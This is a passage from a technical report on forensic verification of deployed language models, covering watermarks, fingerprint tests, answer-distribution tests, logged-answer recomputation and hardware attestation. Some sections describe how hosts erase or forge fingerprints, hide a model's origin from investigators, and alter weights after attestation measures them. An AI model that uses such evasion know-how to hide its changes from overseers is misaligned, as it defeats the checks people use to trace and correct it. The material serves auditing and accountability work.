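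These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they move in steps of one eighth, which suggests an eight-bit mark. An unrelated model would match all eight bits by chance once in 256 times. Ding and colleagues also compute a score for the mark's strength. In a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, every bit was still correct, but the score had fallen from 3.75 to 0.66. An unmarked Qwen model scored higher, at 1.37, so a developer using this method would have to set the score's threshold separately for each model.

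### Secret questions and answers

A developer that can't get the user's file can still test the model by asking it secret questions, if the developer trained it to give odd replies to them. Instructional Fingerprinting, a method from 2024, trains the model to give the same random string in reply to eight questions made of random characters. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with unexpected answers. For example, the marked model answers "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany.

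Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, found that models often lose such answers in ordinary use. Their alternative spreads a faint statistical signal through everything the model writes on one kind of request, in their main tests requests in French:

1. At each word fragment, a secret key and the preceding fragments divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
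2. The developer trains the model to favour green fragments slightly in French and to behave as before elsewhere.
3. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 1,000 questions in French and counts the green fragments in the answers.

Leaving out a correction for repeated text, the test statistic is

Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n),

where g is the share of green fragments found, γ the share expected by chance and n the number of fragments. Suppose γ is 50% and a model produces 52%. In one answer of 200 fragments, Z is 0.57, which means nothing. Over 100 such answers Z is 5.7, which an unmarked model would reach less than once in 100 million tests.

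Gloaguen and colleagues used each method to mark three models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They then changed the models and tried five times to detect the mark. The table shows the number of cases in which all five attempts succeeded.

| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Quantization | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
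| Pruning (setting 20% or 50% of weights to zero) | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| A short system prompt | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The French watermark also survived fine-tuning on French conversations, which should have weakened it most. The main tests did not include merging. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists merging among the changes that can weaken secret answers, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats it as a separate problem. Until there are figures on how well a particular mark survives merging, the developer should test this by merging its own marked model with a few others.

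Another approach, *GaussMark* (2025), adds a little random noise to the weights and uses the noise as the key. The developer tests whether a text is statistically related to that noise, at a chosen false positive rate. Gloaguen and colleagues think that watermarks meant to cover all of an open model's text are not ready for use, because they reduce the text's quality and ordinary fine-tuning can erase them.

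A developer can also give each customer a differently marked copy. Uchida and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) is a recent version for language models. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the developer describes a secret question and its answer, such as a customer number, and a generator produces the change to the weights without a new training run. *LineageMark* (2026) is for chains of derived models, where several contributors each add a mark. A customer's mark in a harmful model shows whose copy the model came from, but the customer may have passed that copy on before anyone changed it.

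### How often keys match by chance

Secret answers are evidence only if unrelated models rarely give them. Suppose a developer has 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model matches each one with probability 0.01. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 20. Adding up the results for five or more matches gives about 1.4 in a million. A single match proves little, since an unrelated model would produce at least one 18% of the time.

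The result is sensitive to the assumed match rate of 0.01. If the true rate is 0.03, an unmarked model produces five or more matches about 260 times in a million. An unmarked model might well say "Deutsch", so the developer has to measure the rate on unrelated models.

Dependence between the keys raises the chance of a false match far more. Suppose the 20 questions form four groups of five, and a model that matches one question in a group matches all five. Each question still has a 1% chance of matching, but matching one group is now enough to reach five. The probability of five or more matches becomes 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, which is nearly 29,000 times higher than if the questions were independent. The eight questions of Instructional Fingerprinting share one answer, so multiplying their probabilities together would be invalid. That method relies on the answer being a random string that no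 other model would produce.

The developer can calculate a figure as small as 1.4 in a million but can't realistically confirm it by experiment, so an expert who gives it to a court has to explain why the keys are independent.

### Fragile marks and sensitive inputs

An investigator who has the weights and a reference hash can detect any change without a fragile mark, and hashing doesn't alter the model. Fragile marks are more useful when outsiders can only query the model. But Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, point out that embedding a mark alters the model and often makes it perform worse. They instead use sensitive inputs, which are prompts whose answers are likely to change when the weights do. The developer only has to record the original model's answers before release.

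The method began with image classifiers. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of it on three types of image network. When the weights changed, the specially made images changed label more often than ordinary ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points depending on the version. The paper's main concern is that a dishonest host can recognise such inputs. Language models are harder to test because they choose words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

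Hu and colleagues therefore search for prompts with a high value of

S − λH,

where H measures how unpredictable the next word fragment is, and S how strongly H responds to small changes in the weights. A good prompt has an almost certain answer that a small change would upset. Building one requires the weights, and 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two graphics processors. To test a suspect model, they send each prompt up to 100 times. They look for answers that the original almost never gave, and for a mix of answers that a different temperature (the setting for randomness) could not explain.

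They tested five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights:

| Change | Flagged with one prompt | Flagged with five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75–88% | almost 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 32–64% | 98–100% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 38–82% | 97–100% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 62–86% | almost 100% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.2–1.5% | 0.01–0.5% |

After ten steps of training the smallest model on poisoned data, the detection rate was 38% with one prompt and 98.8% with five. If the test flagged a model whenever any of five independent prompts raised an alarm, the detection rate would be 91% and false alarms would rise to about 7%. Hu and colleagues report a higher detection rate than this, and fewer false alarms than with one prompt. The results must depend on how the test combines the five prompts, and an investigator would need to know that rule before using the error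 rates.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found prompts that are sensitive to changes in a model's weights, without needing access to the weights. A model with its randomness set to zero should always choose the most probable next token. On some prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and tiny numerical variations make the answer alternate. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers found these prompts by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that got more than one answer. On nine models with up to 9 billion weights, the test distinguished a model from a copy trained for one extra step with an AUROC of 0.87.

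If the two tied answers are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same answer every time when a prompt is run three times, but only a 1 in 512 chance when it is run ten times. Chauvin and colleagues ran each prompt three times but averaged the results over five prompts.

Both methods therefore work on language models, at least on fairly small ones under controlled conditions. Their sensitivity is also a drawback in a dispute over alteration because an alarm, like a hash mismatch, may mean only that someone quantized the model. Different hardware or serving software can also change the answers even if the weights haven't changed. The original answers must have been recorded before the incident. If a developer's robust mark is intact but the sensitive answers have changed, an investigator has good evidence that the model is an altered descendant of the developer's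 model.

### When the mark is missing

If the developer doesn't find a robust mark, the user's model may have a different origin. It is also possible that ordinary fine-tuning erased the mark, the user removed it on purpose, a system prompt suppressed the secret answers, or the developer tested with the wrong key.

The more often a mark survives fine-tuning, the stronger the evidence from its absence. Gloaguen and colleagues detected Instructional Fingerprinting in only 15 of 90 attempts after fine-tuning. The mark was therefore missing 83% of the time in models that descended from the marked ones, against practically 100% in unrelated models. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the mark's absence is almost no evidence of where the model came from. For the French watermark, which survived every fine-tune in the test, absence would be much stronger evidence, but only if the user's changes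 resembled the tested ones.

The developer may also never have marked the release. In these experiments, researchers marked their own copies of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models, so the results are not evidence that the official releases carry marks. A developer may keep a mark secret because a known mark is easier to remove, so its public silence doesn't show that a model is unmarked. The investigator should ask the developer whether it marked that exact version, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

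### Competing claims to the same model

If a user adds a second mark to the developer's marked model, the user and the developer can each produce a key that matches it. The investigator should then test each party's earliest copy for the other's mark. The developer's copy should not contain the user's mark, but the user's supposed original will contain the developer's unless the user removed it.

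A rival can also invent a key without changing the model. With the method of Uchida and colleagues, the rival chooses a message and draws a random table after seeing the weights. About half the rows give the wrong bit, and reversing the signs in those rows corrects them. The table then extracts the message without error from a model the rival had no part in making. With secret questions, the rival can ask the model strange questions, write down the answers and present them as keys. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that anyone able to query a model can derive its natural fingerprints and claim them.

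Russinovich and Salem (2024) proposed a defence for secret questions in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash*. According to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the method determines the answer to each question separately for each owner. A rival who only collected a model's existing answers would then have trouble finding any that fit the rule.

A dated deposit gives more general protection. Before release, the developer gives a third party the key, the detection procedure and the threshold, or publishes a hash of them in a public log. The developer can then show that it did not make the key to fit the disputed model. *VOW* (2026) describes a similar scheme for watermarks in generated text, in which the provider publishes a signed record that fixes the key and the detector before use. A deposit made after the weights became public is much weaker evidence, because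 by then anyone could have constructed a matching key.

Even a dated key can lose its value once others know it. A user who learns the secret answers could train a different model to give them and then blame the developer for what that model did. The developer should therefore keep some keys unused and reveal only as many as each test requires. Gloaguen and colleagues add that a mark would not normally settle ownership by itself and that a claimant would also need records such as training data, computing logs or electricity bills.

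## Testing a model that can only be queried

A mark helps only if the developer placed it before release. An investigator often has neither a mark nor the weights, and can only send requests to a service and read the answers. An expert examining a company's chatbot on behalf of an injured person is in this position. So is a developer that suspects a company's website of running an altered copy of the developer's model.

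Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists models that gave wrong answers: SOLAR answered that it was GPT-3, Phi-3-mini that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B that DeepMind made it. The usual cause is training on text generated by other companies' models. Whoever runs the service can also put a false name in the system prompt.

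### Identifying a model by its answers

Even wrong answers can identify a model, because different models give different wrong answers. LLMmap sends the model eight fixed questions. Pasquini and colleagues chose them from about 50 candidates, looking for answers that vary between models but stay much the same when one model runs under another system prompt or with more randomness. The candidates included "Who created you?", harmful requests (each model refuses in its own words) and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network then uses the eight answers to pick one of the models it was trained to recognize.

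LLMmap identified the correct model from among 42 versions 95% of the time, under system prompts that were not used in its training. Its accuracy was 81% for models that were missing from its training but present in its database of answers. In the 42-version test, it was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with relatives such as Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version. This is the worst kind of error in a dispute over alteration, because the dispute is about the difference between a released model and a fine-tuned copy.

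LLMPrint, the method of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tests whether a model descends from a particular release. It works as follows:

1. The developer, who has the released weights, picks two words and searches for a prompt that makes the model only just prefer the first word to the second, with both far ahead of any other word.
2. The developer repeats this for about 300 pairs of words.
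3. The investigator sends each prompt to the examined service 100 times and notes which word of the pair opens the answer more often.
4. The investigator counts the share of preferences that match the released model's.

An unrelated model has no reason to share such narrow preferences, but some will match by chance. The threshold is therefore

τ = μ + zσ,

where μ is the average share of matches in unrelated models, σ its standard deviation and z the chosen margin. If unrelated models matched on 50% of the prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, a margin of 3 would put the threshold at 62%.

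Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of five open models. Using only the models' answers, it identified 87–96% of the further-trained descendants and 81–98% of the quantized ones, depending on the base model. The false positive rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, at 1.5%. For that base model, a match was about 63 times more probable for a further-trained descendant than for an unrelated model (0.938 divided by 0.015). Most of the descendants it missed had lost much of their general ability. A full test takes 30,000 requests, which a service may not allow.

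Like a robust mark, a match is evidence of descent, not of alteration.

### Changes that defeat identification

LeafBench, a benchmark by Shao, Li and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025), tests how well fingerprints survive ordinary use. It contains 149 models built from seven base models and covers 13 conditions, including the plain pre-trained model. The table shows the range of AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, for four methods that use only a model's answers, including LLMmap.

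| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain pre-trained model | 0.59–0.77 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.63–0.76 |
| General fine-tuning | 0.51–0.62 |
| Fine-tuning of a small part of the model, as with LoRA | 0.51–0.66 |
| Quantization | 0.53–0.74 |
| Merging | 0.57–0.67 |
| Distillation | 0.52–0.57 |
| System prompts (three kinds) | 0.59–0.76 |
| Different sampling settings | 0.62–0.76 |
| Retrieved documents added to the request | 0.57–0.70 |
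| Simple attempts at disguise | 0.60–0.77 |

Changes to the weights reduced detection accuracy the most, and some methods performed close to chance after fine-tuning or distillation. System prompts and sampling settings reduced it less. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the four methods found only 23–36% of the true descendants. Two methods that read the weights directly found 94% and 99%.

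In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to functions in each layer that compress its results, so that information about the weights is lost before any text appears. Their method replaces words in a question with near-synonyms and measures how the answer changes, which in their analysis preserves more of that information. They report that it beats earlier answer-based methods on LeafBench.

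LeafBench did not include LLMPrint, whose developers report far better results on their own collection of models. The two sets of figures are hard to compare, and no independent test has shown which is closer to what an investigator would find. One comparison, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, is consistent with LeafBench's results. They ran LLMmap on descendants of Llama-3-8B, and it recognised 79% of the further-trained ones but only 33% of the quantized ones. It also wrongly matched 56% of the unrelated quantized models.

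Fixed questions can also fail because a medical assistant may refuse a question about code, and a long system prompt may affect an answer more than the question does. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore generates questions that suit the service's subject, then compares the service's answers and follow-up answers with those of candidate models. In tests with 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, it identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The right model was among the top five 92.1% of the time, so the method is better for producing a shortlist than for proving which model the service uses.

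### Deliberate evasion

The LeafBench conditions are mostly things people do for ordinary reasons, but someone who runs an altered model and expects an investigation may try to hide its origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that such a host could make on ten schemes that need only query access. Most of these schemes, such as Instructional Fingerprinting, rely on keys inserted before release. The attacks made 94–100% of the identifying queries fail for nine schemes and 65% fail for the tenth, a watermark limited to certain subjects. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

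The ten did not include LLMmap or LLMPrint. In trials by LLMPrint's own developers, an attacker who had the secret prompts could evade it completely, but one who knew only the general idea almost never succeeded.

These results weaken a negative finding much more than a positive one. If a host had a motive to hide the model's origin, a missing fingerprint is weak evidence that the model came from somewhere else, and the investigator should ask a court or regulator for access to the weights. A match keeps most of its value as evidence, because Nasery and colleagues studied how to hide a fingerprint, not how to fake one.

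### The two-sample test

If the investigator has a reference copy, a more direct approach is to collect many answers from the service and from the copy and test whether both sets come from the same distribution. Single answers are no use for this, since a model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between the two sets as

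D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer).

The test compares only answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 28% of positions on average, two service answers at 30%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 22%. Then D = 0.28 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.14. If both sets came from the same distribution, D would be close to zero.

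To test whether a D of 0.14 is larger than chance would explain, the investigator pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups and computes D again. If 5 of 1,000 such shuffles give a D of 0.14 or more, the p-value is about 0.006.

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue short passages from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each side. With a 5% false positive rate, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of five models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the examples were computer code unrelated to the test prompts. It detected the substitution of a different model every time, except between some closely related Llama models.

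On LeafBench, the same test scored 0.51 on fine-tuned models. This is a poor result for a fingerprint but not a fault in the test, which is meant to detect any difference between models, including between a fine-tuned model and its parent.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 did. This matters when a user rents an open model from a hosting company, because the host may have changed the model without telling the user or the developer.

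Their audit compared a service with two versions of the reference copy, at full and half precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. In a dispute over alteration, if the user claims only to have quantized the model, the investigator can likewise add a quantized reference copy, as when comparing files. Finding no difference from that copy is consistent with the user's account but doesn't prove it, because the test misses many real differences.

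### Tracking a hosted model over time

The reference sample can also come from the same service at an earlier date, in which case the test shows whether the service has changed. Repeating the test every day with 250 answers is expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper signals. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each possible first token of its answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) runs a two-sample test on these probabilities, which costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reports dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial services.

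Many services don't report probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues use nearly tied prompts, which need only the text of the answers and cost about a thirtieth as much as existing methods. They easily found such prompts for most of the services they tried.

For agents, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording. *AgentProv* (2026) gives an agent standard tasks, records how often it picks each option, and measures the distance between two sets of frequencies by adding up the squared differences. If an agent's rate of searching falls from 50% to 30%, its rate of sending e-mails rises from 30% to 50%, and its rate of asking the user stays at 20%, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

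All these trackers need a record from before the change. After an incident, the investigator should ask whether the developer, the user or an outside monitor was keeping one.

### Recomputing logged answers

If the answers from the incident were logged, the investigator can check them against the claimed model without querying the service. One way is to send the logged request to the reference copy and compare the answers. By default, random sampling and rounding often make the answers differ even if nobody changed anything.

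A language model can give different answers to the same input even with its randomness off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with this setting and produced 80 different answers. This can happen because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. In a language model, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. One early difference in wording can then change the rest of the answer. Special software can remove this variation, but only if the model, program and hardware stay fixed.

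DiFR avoids the problem by not generating a new answer. The investigator feeds the logged request and answer into the reference copy and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have made the same choice at that point. Most current serving programs choose a token by computing

total = score + temperature × noise

for every candidate and taking the highest. The noise comes from a random number generator, and anyone who knows its starting number (the seed) can reproduce it. An invented example with a temperature of 1:

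| Candidate | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| "approve" | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| "delete" | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The reference copy would choose "refuse". If the log has "approve", the gap is 0.3, which rounding might explain. If it has "delete", the gap is 4.2, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The investigator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from unaltered runs on several kinds of hardware.

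Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion weights. In unaltered runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Detecting 4-bit quantization almost perfectly took about 300 tokens, and detecting lower precision in the model's working memory alone took 1,000 to 5,000. A rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect. The standard version of the test missed this change in the largest model when the unaltered runs came from mixed hardware.

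The main tests covered quantization, a wrong seed and altered sampling, but not fine-tuning or refusal removal. An edit that affects only harmful requests may leave ordinary answers almost unchanged, so the investigator should check the disputed answer as well as a general sample of answers. A short answer may have too few tokens for a firm result.

For the full check, the log must contain:

- the exact text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
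- the tokens of the answer
- the seed, temperature and other sampling settings
- the model version and its numerical precision

The assembled text is often missing; OpenClaw, for example, doesn't save it. The seed is unnecessary if the temperature was zero. If the temperature was higher and the seed is missing, the investigator can measure how improbable the logged answer is under the reference copy, but for changes such as quantization this takes roughly five to ten times more tokens than with the seed and is easier to fool.

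Another approach is to save a short summary of the model's internal activations with each answer. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, saves the 128 largest values in the last layer. Their own version detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. Someone has to set up this record-keeping before the incident. A valid summary also doesn't prove that the model wrote the answer, only that it could have processed the text. A person could write an answer by hand, run it through the genuine model and save the resulting summary.

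A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust whoever keeps the log, but such a proof takes too long to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, plus 23 days of preparation.

### What a difference in the answers can mean

A two-sample test that finds a difference does not identify its cause. Gao and colleagues assume that both sides use the same sampling settings, so a higher temperature can produce the same alarm as new weights. A system prompt or a filter that replaces some answers can also produce it.

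The cause may also be an unintended fault. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely next token, and some answers to English requests contained Thai or Chinese characters. An outsider comparing answers might have suspected that the model's weights were different.

The investigator can narrow the causes by changing the reference copy one step at a time. If the service differs from the plain copy, but the difference disappears once the copy runs with the system prompt the user has disclosed, the answers give no reason to suspect the weights. If the difference remains under every disclosed setting, changed weights become more likely, though an undisclosed filter would have the same effect. Adding a fingerprint test such as LLMPrint helps only partly. A fingerprint match together with a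 failed two-sample test suggests that the service runs the developer's model with something changed, but the change could still be in the prompt.

The service may also have changed since the incident, so the investigator needs the deployment or routing records before relying on a live test. Without those records, the investigator can resend the logged requests and compare the new answers with the old ones. This is a weak substitute, because an ordinary log rarely holds ten answers to one request and only a large change would stand out.

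## Attestation records of what was loaded and run

Attestation can provide evidence of what a service was running earlier, whereas querying the service tests only what is running on the day of the test. A chip in the machine signs a statement of which software or model the machine loaded, and an investigator can check the signature months later. This works only if somebody switched attestation on and started saving the statements before the incident.

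Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), name the roles involved:

| Role | Task | In a dispute over alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that ran the AI system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values an unaltered system should produce | The developer |
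| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | The investigator |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The court, regulator or insurer |

One party can fill several roles. A developer that hosts its own model could run the attester, supply the reference values and act as verifier. An outsider should then ask for the signed evidence, not just the developer's verdict on it.

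### Measuring each component before it runs

Measuring a component means computing its hash. Code the manufacturer fixed in the chip measures the first program and then starts it. That program measures the next one before starting it, and so on. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, the chain ends with the operating system, but they note that the operating system can also measure an application. For an AI system, the chain should continue to the model file and the system prompt, which requires software that measures them.

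The chip keeps a running value. Software can't set this value directly and can only ask the chip to update it:

new value = hash(old value, measurement).

Suppose a user deletes one line from an agent's system prompt, "Ask before sending money", and changes nothing else. With invented codes, much shorter than real ones, and a starting value of 0000, the two chains might look like this:

| Component | Measurement, original | Running value, original | Measurement, edited | Running value, edited |
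|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3b90 | 5e17 | 3b90 | 5e17 |
| Operating system | c2d4 | 91ab | c2d4 | 91ab |
| Model file | 70fe | 2c68 | 70fe | 2c68 |
| System prompt | 18a5 | e4d3 | b67c | 07f9 |

The final value is 07f9 instead of e4d3. If the user had changed the firmware, all four running values would have differed, because each depends on the ones before it.

The final value alone doesn't show which component changed. To find that out, the verifier needs the list of individual measurements, which the machine stores separately. If applying the formula to the list gives the signed final value, the list is genuine. In this case, it shows that the system prompt changed. The verifier still needs both versions of the text to find the deleted line.

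Each program measures the next one before it runs, so an altered program can't keep its own alteration out of the record. But it can falsify later measurements, so the verifier can't rely on any that come after an unknown component.

To get a signed report, the verifier sends the machine a random number, known as a challenge or nonce. The chip signs the challenge together with the running value, using a key that exists only inside the hardware. The verifier then checks that:

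1. the signature leads back to genuine hardware through the manufacturer's certificates
2. the challenge is the one just sent, so the machine isn't replaying an old report
3. the measurements match the reference values.

The developer's signed manifest can supply the reference value for the model file. If the user wrote the system prompt, only the user can supply a reference value for it, ideally by depositing a copy with a third party in advance.

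These measurements describe components as they were when loaded. If an agent later rewrites its instructions, the running value stays the same unless the software measures the instruction file again on the next read. Someone who controls the operating system might also alter the weights in memory after they are measured.

### Confidential computing on processors and graphics chips

Confidential computing is meant to prevent changes in memory by running the software in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the host's operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips extend the protection to the graphics processor, which does most of the computation for large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and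 Grunseid, 2026) explains that the graphics chip produces its own report, which the verifier checks along with the processor's.

A developer can also use attestation to control where a model runs. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report satisfies the service's policy. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST with a co-author at Intel, describes a prototype of this arrangement. It presents the arrangement as protection for valuable models and private data, provided that the platform has its security updates and attestation has confirmed its configuration. The arrangement would also help in a dispute over alteration, because a user who never held the decrypted weights could hardly have fine-tuned them, and the key service could log which machine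 received the key and when.

The protection slows the machine down, and how much depends heavily on the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) covers both processors and graphics chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single rented graphics chip, and Asad and Grunseid tested a newer generation of chip.

| Test | Hardware and work | Cost of the protected mode |
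|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Intel processors, Llama 2 models | Under 10% of throughput; under 20% more delay |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% of throughput |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Nvidia H100, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15.0% and 17.5% of throughput; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% of throughput |
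| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200, standard software | 30–40% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% of throughput |

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation itself takes. The table therefore shows the overhead of the protected environment, but not of making a signed record for every answer.

### Binding a record to a particular answer

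A report made at startup can show which model a server loaded, but not that the model wrote a particular message later. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 address this by also hashing the input and output and including both hashes in the signed report.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model and a safety test inside a protected environment, which signs a record linking the model's hash to the score and publishes it in a public log. When someone later uses the model, the environment checks that it has loaded the same one, then signs a record linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the model driving at the time was the audited one.

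The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Going without a graphics chip raised the cost about 22-fold, and the protection then slightly more than doubled it, so the table above is a better guide to the cost of a current system.

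The prototype can also quantize a model inside the protected environment and sign a record linking the hash of the original to the hash of the quantized copy. A user could produce this record to show that they only quantized the model, which would settle one of the most common disputes about altered files without the investigator having to repeat the conversion or run a statistical test.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) also define a signed record for fine-tuning, which contains the hashes of the starting model, the training data, the settings and the resulting model. For a chat, the record covers the model, the latest question, the answer and the conversation so far. They built the system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 and tested it with models of about 4 and 8 billion weights. The records added less than 11% to the running time of common operations,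 compared with the same protected machine without them. Large datasets can add much more time: computing statistics on a collection of novels took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the system read the data from disk and hashed each item as it went.

For an agent, the record also has to cover the scaffold. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a record that includes the system prompt along with the model, the inputs and the output. *KNOX* (2026) is designed for agents that use several models, and its records identify which model produced each output so that nobody can silently swap one for another. It also records whether each tool call passed the applicable checks before the tool ran. Both systems hash the weights only once per run, which reduces computation but relies on the protected environment to prevent later changes to them.

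A simpler design uses a TPM, a common security chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds the hash of an agent's recorded outcome to the challenge that the chip signs, so a substituted outcome no longer matches the signature. The experiment used made-up agent data and tested only whether this binding between outcome and signature works. The binding also doesn't show that the model would produce the same outcome again.

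### Cryptographic proofs of inference

All these records depend on trusting a chip and its manufacturer. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which, much like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

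Checking can be much cheaper than recomputing. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and a random test can catch a wrong product. Take a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix X with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (2, 1), and compares two results:

- X times r is (16, 22), and W times that is (60, 136).
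- The claimed product times r is also (60, 136).

If the last entry had been 51, the second result would have been (60, 137). For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this check needs over a thousand times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Proof systems use more elaborate versions that also keep the weights hidden.

Whoever makes the proof must do the heavy computation. Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that comes to about 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights, not counting preparation. The graphics chip that Schnabl and colleagues used for comparison generated 202 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model. Proving an answer would therefore take roughly 100,000 times as long as generating it. The estimate dates from 2025 at the latest, so newer provers may be faster, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026)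 still describes such proofs as prohibitive and hardware records as the efficient alternative. At these speeds, proofs suit small models or a few decisive tokens.

One advantage of a proof for an investigator is that the developer can make it after the incident, provided the commitment predates the incident and the full input, output and sampling settings survive. Without handing over the weights, the developer could then show whether its secret model gives the disputed answer. Like rerunning a log on a reference copy, this shows what the model does with that text, but not which model was running during the incident.

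### What an investigator needs from a record

A record helps after harm if someone stored it at the time, if it covers the scaffold as well as the weights, and if it is tied to the particular output in dispute. A report made during the investigation can't replace a stored record, because a user who has since restored the original model will pass every check. A record of the weights alone would miss the deleted line in the example above. Without a link to the output, a user could keep an unaltered model running for the records while another produced the disputed output.

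The texts also have to be kept, because most of these systems sign hashes, and nobody can recover a conversation from its hash. But if the user and the developer produce different transcripts, investigators can use the hash to tell which one matches the record.

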